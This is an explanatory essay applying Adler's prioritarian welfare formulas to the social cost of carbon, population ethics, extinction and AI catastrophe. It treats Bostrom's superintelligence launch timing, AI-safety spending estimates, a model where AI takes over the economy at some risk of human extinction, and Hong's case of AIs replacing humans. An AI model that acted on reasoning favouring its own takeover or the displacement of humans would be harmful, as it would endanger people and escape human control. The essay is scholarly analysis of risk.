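Adler, Anthoff and colleagues (2017), in *Priority for the worse-off and the social cost of carbon*, calculated the social cost of carbon using a prioritarian social welfare function. The social cost of carbon is the loss of present consumption that would reduce social welfare as much as emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The Obama administration used an estimate of the social cost of carbon to evaluate major regulations.

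The study used RICE, a regional model of the climate and the world economy. It compared the usual utilitarian SWF, which discounts well-being over time, with a prioritarian SWF that does not. In the central case, the utilitarian discount rate was 1% a year, and the prioritarian SWF used a γ of 1 and set the zero of well-being at $500 a year. The researchers also varied how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

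If Americans bear the cost, the prioritarian figure is between $2,000 and $5,100 a ton in 2015 dollars, depending on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. The discounted utilitarian figure is between $300 and $2,000. Both are high because losing a dollar harms an American little compared with the harm climate damage does in poor regions. Both are much lower if Africans pay, or if every region pays in proportion to its consumption.

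The prioritarian SWF also drops time discounting, so these figures do not isolate the effect of priority. Dropping discounting raises the cost of carbon, while priority lowers it if the people who pay are poorer than those who benefit later. At the central settings the prioritarian figure was higher, although the gap narrowed when the value of an extra dollar fell faster as income rose. If an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, undiscounted utilitarianism produces extreme carbon costs. A γ of only 0.3 gave enough priority to prevent them without time discounting.

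A figure of several thousand dollars also does not show that cutting emissions is the best use of American money. Adler and colleagues note that the United States could instead send the money to poorer regions. If the transfer involved no losses, cutting emissions would do more good than sending the money to Africa only if the cuts cost less per ton than the much lower African figure.

The study has little bearing on catastrophe because RICE assumes that every region keeps growing and that each ton of emissions does a known amount of damage. The study also held the population fixed and ignored inequality within regions. In a model where some poor regions might collapse, the future victims could be worse off than the people who pay to cut emissions, and giving priority to the worse off would then tend to raise the social cost of carbon.

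### People who may never be born

Adler's main framework assumes that the same people exist in every outcome. It can count the deaths of everyone alive when humanity dies out, but not the absence of the people who would have been born afterwards. Adler drops this assumption in the last chapter of the 2025 book. The revised prioritarian formula adds up, for everyone who exists in an outcome,

g(w) − g(c)

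Here w is the person's lifetime well-being and c is the level above which a new life makes the outcome better. Total prioritarianism sets c at the level of a life exactly as good as never existing. Critical-level prioritarianism usually sets it higher, so a new life must be more than barely worth living to make the outcome better.

The choice of c greatly affects how much value each future life adds. Suppose that non-existence has a well-being of 0, that g is the square root, and that future people would have a well-being of 80. Each future life adds √80, or 8.94, if c is 0, but only √80 − √64, or 0.94, if c is 64. Raising c from 0 to 64 therefore reduces the value of a life by a factor of more than nine. For a utilitarian, the same change reduces it by a factor of five, from 80 to 16.

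In effect, the formula treats a person who is never born like someone who lives but only reaches level c, so absences can be compared with deaths. If someone who would have reached 80 dies at 40, the loss is √80 − √40, or 2.62. The absence of one future person who would have reached 80 counts as much as 3.4 such deaths if c is 0, but only 0.36 of one if c is 64.

Under total prioritarianism, the Atkinson function gives a new life infinite value if γ is 1 or more and the zero of g coincides with non-existence. To avoid this, Adler and Treich suggest setting the zero of g lower. The table uses a zero 10 units lower and shows how many deaths at age 40 are as bad as the absence of one person who would have reached 80.

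| Level above which a new life counts as good | Utilitarian | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 10 |
| 64 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

If c is 0 (the first row), giving more priority to the worse off makes a missing life count for more, because an unborn person counts as very badly off and bringing them into existence has high priority. If c is 64 (the second row), it makes a missing life count for less, because an unborn person counts as better off than someone who dies at 40. Whether prioritarians should care more or less than utilitarians about extinction therefore depends on c.

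The formula extends easily to risk under the ex post rule, because the analyst can weight each possible life by its probability. It does not extend in any obvious way under the ex ante rule, which requires assigning an expected well-being to people who may never exist.

### Total, critical-level or average?

Total views imply what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Prioritarianism makes this worse in one respect, because it takes fewer of those lives to outweigh the excellent ones. With the square root as g and c at 0, just over 90 billion people at a well-being of 1 outweigh 10 billion people at 81, compared with just over 810 billion under utilitarianism.

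A critical level above 0 avoids this conclusion, but it implies that adding some good lives makes the world worse. If the critical level c is 64, adding a person with a well-being of 49 changes social welfare by √49 − √64, or −1, even though that person is glad to be alive and nobody else is affected.

Average views rank outcomes by average well-being, or by the average of g applied to it. Adler rejects them because, like expected EDE, they let the ranking depend on people the choice does not affect. In his example, adding Antonio, with well-being 30, to a world with two people at 40 and 10 raises the average from 25 to 26.7. If the other two are at 100 and 60, adding him lowers the average from 80 to 63.3. An average view can also favour creating someone whose life is worse than non-existence if everyone else is even worse off.

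The difference between these views may shrink in very large populations. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas have shown that many non-additive views, including the average view, rank options much as an additive view does when the unaffected part of the population is large enough. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived, with an average well-being of 30. Adding a billion people at 80 raises the average by about 0.5, and adding a billion at 30 leaves it unchanged. The average view therefore behaves almost like critical-level utilitarianism with c at 30. This result is less useful for evaluating extinction, because the people who might still be born could far outnumber everyone who has lived so far.

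### How Adler's position has changed

In *Future Generations*, Adler (2009) argued that future people deserve the same weight as present people when the population is fixed. He was much less sure about people whose existence depends on the choice. He tentatively found it plausible that an analyst should ignore a person's interests when comparing an outcome in which that person exists with one in which they do not. On that view, extinction would be bad only because of its effects on people who exist either way.

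By 2015, Adler and Treich were presenting critical-level prioritarianism as a plausible general formula for climate policy, with the critical level c set above the level of a life just worth living. They valued it because it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and never favours creating a life not worth living.

Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, supports total prioritarianism instead. He had analysed the underlying model in earlier work, including the chapter *Claims across Outcomes and Population Ethics* (2022). In this model, people have a claim to whichever outcome is better for them, and one outcome can be better than another only because of such claims. The 2024 article counts everyone who exists in at least one of the two outcomes being compared, and allows existence to be better or worse for a person than non-existence.

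Many philosophers find that comparison incoherent, because a person who never exists cannot be worse off. Adler provisionally adopts a reply by Gustaf Arrhenius, Wlodek Rabinowicz and Nils Holtug, who argue that if a person exists, existing can be better for them than never existing, and that this claim attributes nothing to them in the world where they don't exist. He grants that the issue is difficult, but thinks his approach fails without this reply. If nobody's existence could be better or worse for them than never existing, a world of wonderful lives would be no better than a world in which entirely different people had terrible ones.

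The model conflicts with critical levels above non-existence. Adding a person with well-being of 49 must be an improvement, because that person has a claim to exist and nobody has a claim against it. The model also leads to the Repugnant Conclusion in three steps. If 990 people at 0, for whom existing is neither better nor worse, are added to 10 people at 80, the outcome is equally good because nobody gains or loses. Sharing the total equally then gives everyone 0.8, which is an improvement by the Pigou-Dalton principle. Raising everyone to 1 is better for all of them. A thousand people at 1 are therefore better than 10 people at 80.

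Adler accepts this result as a drawback of the model, and notes that several population ethicists no longer consider it a sufficient reason to reject a theory. He is more cautious in the 2025 book than in the article, ruling out average views but staying neutral between total and critical-level prioritarianism. His published work therefore does not settle how much future lives count.

### What preventing extinction is worth

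How much this gap matters depends on how many people would live in the future. Suppose extinction would kill 8 billion people at a well-being of 40 who would otherwise reach 80, and would prevent 100 billion later lives at 80. With the square root as g, the deaths count for 21 billion units. The missing lives count for 894 billion (98% of the total loss) if c is 0, and 94 billion (82%) if c is 64. With only 10 billion later lives, the shares are 81% and 31%. Even with a critical level, extinction is therefore far worse than the deaths alone, provided the future would be long and people's lives would be above that level.

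In *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2020) built a climate-economy model in which policy changes the probability of extinction. They used a different family of SWFs, number-dampened utilitarianism, in which additional people can count for less as the population grows. Greater aversion to inequality reduced the welfare lost by consuming less today, but it also reduced the gain from making extinction less likely. Low aversion to inequality and a preference for large populations generally favoured the most ambitious climate policy, though in some cases the effect of inequality aversion reversed.

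The critical level matters most if future lives would be poor. If the 100 billion later people would each have a well-being of 49 and c is 64, their lives count for −100 billion, which outweighs the 21 billion for the deaths. Critical-level prioritarianism would then rank extinction as the better outcome. Total prioritarianism would still rank survival far higher, because the later lives would count for 700 billion. Severe warming could push future lives below the critical level, so a policy that prevented extinction but not the warming might be a great success under the total view but a failure under the critical-level view.

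## Catastrophe from advanced AI

Adler does not appear to have written about AI. Other authors have asked how much risk from AI is worth taking and how much governments should spend to reduce it, and their examples can be used to test his formulas. The most detailed example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) when people should launch AI that far exceeds human abilities. He discusses priority for the worse off, citing a 1997 article by Derek Parfit, but does not cite Adler.

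### Bostrom's case for an early launch

The calculation covers only people alive now. Bostrom assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch goes well, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the probability of disaster is x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

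Safety research might lower the risk during a delay, but in the model about 2.5% of people die each year. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its current level. By Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is after 8.8 years, when the risk is down to 32%. Life expectancy is then 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. If the risk halves every year, the best delay is only 3.9 years, because most of the risk is gone by then. If it falls by just 1% a year, launching at once is best, because waiting lowers the risk too little to make up for the deaths.

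Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best delay before launch, because distant centuries then count for less. But if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, discounting shortens the delay, because impatient people want to reach that life sooner. Risk aversion, which Bostrom models by letting each extra year of life add less value than the one before, also favours waiting somewhat longer.

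He also distinguishes the time taken to develop the technology from any pause before its release. Researchers can probably make the fastest safety progress once they have the actual system to study, so in his models the best course is often to develop it quickly and then pause for some months or a few years. He warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less cooperative countries, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

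Bostrom then claims that priority for the worse off favours an even earlier launch. He counts the old, the sick, the poor and the miserable among the worse off. They have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds, and the old and the sick may not survive until a safer launch. He argues that the younger populations of poor countries do not give their people more reason to wait, because their average remaining life expectancy is still shorter than in rich countries.

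### The same gamble under Adler's rules

The following illustration applies Adler's formulas to Bostrom's choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Suppose everyone is 30, lifespans are certain, and each year of life adds one unit of well-being. Lifetime well-being is then 30 if people die now, 70 without superintelligence and 1,430 with it.

| Rule | Highest risk of universal death worth taking |
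|---|---|
| Utilitarian, or ex ante with any γ | 97% |
| Ex post, γ = 0.5 | 91% |
| Ex post, γ = 1 | 78% |
| Ex post, γ = 2 | 42% |

With γ = 1, g is the natural logarithm, which is 3.40 for 30 years, 4.25 for 70 and 7.27 for 1,430. Compared with never launching, success adds 3.02 and disaster subtracts 0.85. A launch is therefore worthwhile if (1 − x) × 3.02 is more than x × 0.85, which is true for any x below 78%. Since everyone has the same prospects, the ex ante rule gives the same limit as utilitarianism, 97%.

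At γ = 2, g has an upper bound, so even an endless life would not raise the limit above 43%. At γ = 1, g has no upper bound, and 14,000 extra years instead of 1,400 would raise the limit from 78% to 86%. The limit would also fall without priority if each extra year added less well-being than the one before. If well-being were the square root of the years lived, the utilitarian limit would also be 91%.

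All these limits are still very high. Even at γ = 2, someone who considered only existing people would accept a 40% risk of universal death if the alternative were never having superintelligence. Adler's rule makes Bostrom's conclusion more cautious without reversing it. The value of future lives, which Bostrom leaves for later work, could make a much bigger difference.

### Whether priority favours the old or the young

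Bostrom considers four ways in which lifespan might affect who counts as worse off, including years remaining, which would make the old worse off, and years already lived, which would make the young worse off. He rejects the second because of a case in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. Bostrom thinks the 10-year-old doesn't have a stronger claim to it. Adler's lifetime view gives the same result, since each of them would live 30 years without the treatment and 50 with it.

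Bostrom finds it more plausible to count total years of life. He argues that most old people in rich countries are worse off than the young by this measure too, because today's children can expect decades of medical progress that will come too late for people who are now about 80. The fourth view is that a life is complete at about 70 and gains little from further years. This view would favour the young and a much later launch, but he considers it mistaken when the extra years would bring restored health.

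Bostrom uses total years of life, which is close to Adler's measure, but applies it to the lives people can expect without superintelligence. The ex post rule also counts the lives they would have if a launch failed, in which case the young would have the shortest lives. The young therefore have a stronger claim to protection, which is a reason to delay the launch if delay makes it safer.

Giving priority to the worse off can favor launching superintelligence either sooner or later, as a second example shows. Suppose launching now has a 10% risk of killing everyone and launching in ten years has a 5% risk. If the launch succeeds, everyone alive at the time gains 1,400 years of life. Some people are so ill that they will die in five years without superintelligence. The table shows how large a share of the population they must be for launching now to be better.

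| Who would die during the wait | Utilitarian | Ex ante, γ = 1 | Ex post, γ = 1 | Ex post, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80-year-olds, when everyone else is 20 | 6.0% | 2.2% | 8.6% | 25% |
| 20-year-olds, when everyone else is 60 | 6.0% | 1.5% | 4.6% | 2.6% |

If the people who cannot wait are old, it takes more of them to make the ex post rule favour haste than to make utilitarianism favour it, and if they are young, it takes fewer. The ex ante rule favours haste in both cases, because people about to die have by far the worst prospects. Bostrom's claim about priority therefore fits the ex ante rule better than the ex post rule, which Adler defends. The first row, where the people who cannot wait are old, is also closer to reality, since most people who die in a given year are old.

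### Objections to the gamble

In a sharp reply, *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work did much to draw attention to future generations. He calls the passage that sets this limit a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies that readers may draw from the paper. He also thinks the model leaves out what people want. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, and many care about what happens after their deaths. Finally, Bostrom doesn't mention consent, whereas Haggstrom would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

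Adler's method could accommodate part of this criticism, because an analyst can estimate well-being from the gambles people would accept. If people would refuse a 1% risk of death to gain a very long life, such a life adds almost nothing to their measured well-being, and the highest acceptable risk falls below 1%. Consent is harder to include, because an SWF ranks outcomes by well-being alone and cannot distinguish a risk that people agreed to take from the same risk imposed on them.

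Bostrom answered similar objections from readers online. He said he wanted to work out what one part of a more complex view implies, and would not argue that counting only existing people is correct. He added that governments in practice do far more for their present citizens than for people who might live in the distant future. On his account, the 97% figure shows when a launch raises life expectancy and was not meant as a level of acceptable risk.

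Another reader discussed a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, a deal that almost anyone would find horrible. Bostrom replied that even if a lottery gave everyone the same chance of being killed, the outcomes would be extremely unequal, and some people care about that.

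Fleurbaey's expected EDE rule supports this reply because it ranks a shared fate as better, but Adler's rule does not, since each person has the same prospects either way. If future generations count and would have good lives, killing 97% for certain is the less bad of the two, because the survivors could have descendants. The reader's example is therefore a stronger objection to leaving future people out than to any particular way of giving priority to the worse off.

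### What governments should spend on prevention

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for spending more on prevention does not depend on future generations. They think an argument from the value of all future lives would also justify extreme sacrifices that voters would never accept, so they use standard cost-benefit analysis and count only American lives.

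Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for a catastrophe from AI that destroys humanity's long-term potential, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. They assume that such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people. On these assumptions, the average American has a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

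Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. If the package lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion. Shulman and Thornley consider a reduction of 0.5 points more likely. With that reduction, the department's main VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

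Adler's simulation of safety rules can be used to estimate how replacing the VSL with the SVRR would change the result. When a rule protects everyone equally and everyone pays the same amount, the highest justified cost per expected life saved is $5.0 million for a utilitarian, $6.5 million at γ = 1 and $9.4 million at γ = 2. Using these figures instead of $7 million gives benefits of $461 billion, $600 billion and $867 billion, all above the cost. The estimate is rough because the simulation deals with much smaller risks and an immediate benefit, but it suggests that the package's benefits would still exceed its cost under the SVRR.

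The SVRR would make more difference if the benefits or costs fell unevenly on young and old or on rich and poor, but it would not make the forecasts more certain. The $646 billion calculation does not justify the package if the package lowers the risk by less than 0.06 points, and the 0.1 figure is Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. The AI part needs a much smaller reduction. At the same values, spending $10 billion on it is justified if it lowers the risk by 0.0015 points.

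The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, arrive at far larger sums, also without citing Adler. They imagine a planner who can keep humans in charge of an economy that grows by 1.75% a year, or let AI take over, which raises growth to 30% but carries some chance of immediate human extinction. The extinction risk the planner will accept depends mostly on θ, a parameter for how quickly extra consumption loses value. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% if θ is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. When θ is above 1, the benefit of consumption has a ceiling, so even explosive growth can add only a limited benefit.

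Growiec and Prettner consider a value of 1.5 realistic but use 1 to calculate what safety is worth, which gives lower figures. Even then, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. It would give up 25% to remove a 1% immediate risk and a further 1% risk after 50 years. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

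That conclusion is more secure than the exact figures, which depend heavily on the consumption level at which well-being is zero. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that they set this level at about 1/47,000 of what people consume today. If today's consumption is $47,000 a year and the zero is at $1,000, as in Adler's main example, their formula gives a tolerable risk of 9% at θ = 1.5 instead of 0.28%.

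They also warn that θ in their model determines both how willing people are to let consumption vary over time and how much extinction risk humanity should accept, although nobody knows whether these attitudes are related. Their general formula includes a separate parameter for inequality between people, but they leave it out of the calculations. Adler's method keeps the declining value of income separate from priority for the worse off, though not completely. Under the ex post rule, raising γ also makes the planner more cautious about risk, as the falling limits in the launch example show.

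### Priority for humanity as a group

AI might also have well-being, in which case an SWF could count it. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, considers future AIs that can turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people can. He assumes that the resources for one happy human could support ten AIs, each with a hundred times the human's well-being. If the human's well-being is 100, each AI's is 10,000. With a square-root g, the human contributes 10 to the total and the ten AIs together contribute 1,000. Prioritarians would therefore approve of replacing the human with the AIs, and by the same reasoning they would approve of replacing all humans. Adler's formula for new lives gives the same result if it counts AIs and their well-being is far enough above the critical level.

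Hong, who does not cite Adler either, avoids this result by applying g to each group's total well-being, with humans as one group and AIs as another. As the AIs' total grows, further gains to them count for less, so at some point keeping a human is better than adding ten more AIs. If AIs are 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being, humanity gets about 0.1% of resources with a square-root g and half with a logarithmic g. Hong also holds that adding a new group makes the world neither better nor worse, so there is no reason to create such AIs in the first place.

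This departs from the foundation of Adler's view, which is priority for worse-off individuals. Suppose 100 AIs have a well-being of 40 each and 10 humans have 90 each. Because the AIs have the larger total (4,000 compared with 900), Hong's rule with a square-root g implies that it is better to take one unit from an AI and give it to a human who is already better off. The Pigou-Dalton principle implies that this transfer makes things worse. Hong accepts that a better-off person can take precedence in this way in order to have a theory that protects humanity.

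Hong's rule also makes the value of helping someone depend on how well other members of their group have fared, including those who died long ago. Adler's separability condition rules this out, but Hong considers it an advantage because it can justify reparations to groups that suffered in the past. He does not say exactly which groups count. If every individual is a separate group, his view becomes ordinary prioritarianism and again favours replacement. Someone who accepts Adler's principles but opposes replacement would need a reason other than the amount and distribution of well-being, such as a right of existing people not to be displaced. Hong thinks there may be such reasons, but he wants an argument that would also persuade people who care only about well-being.
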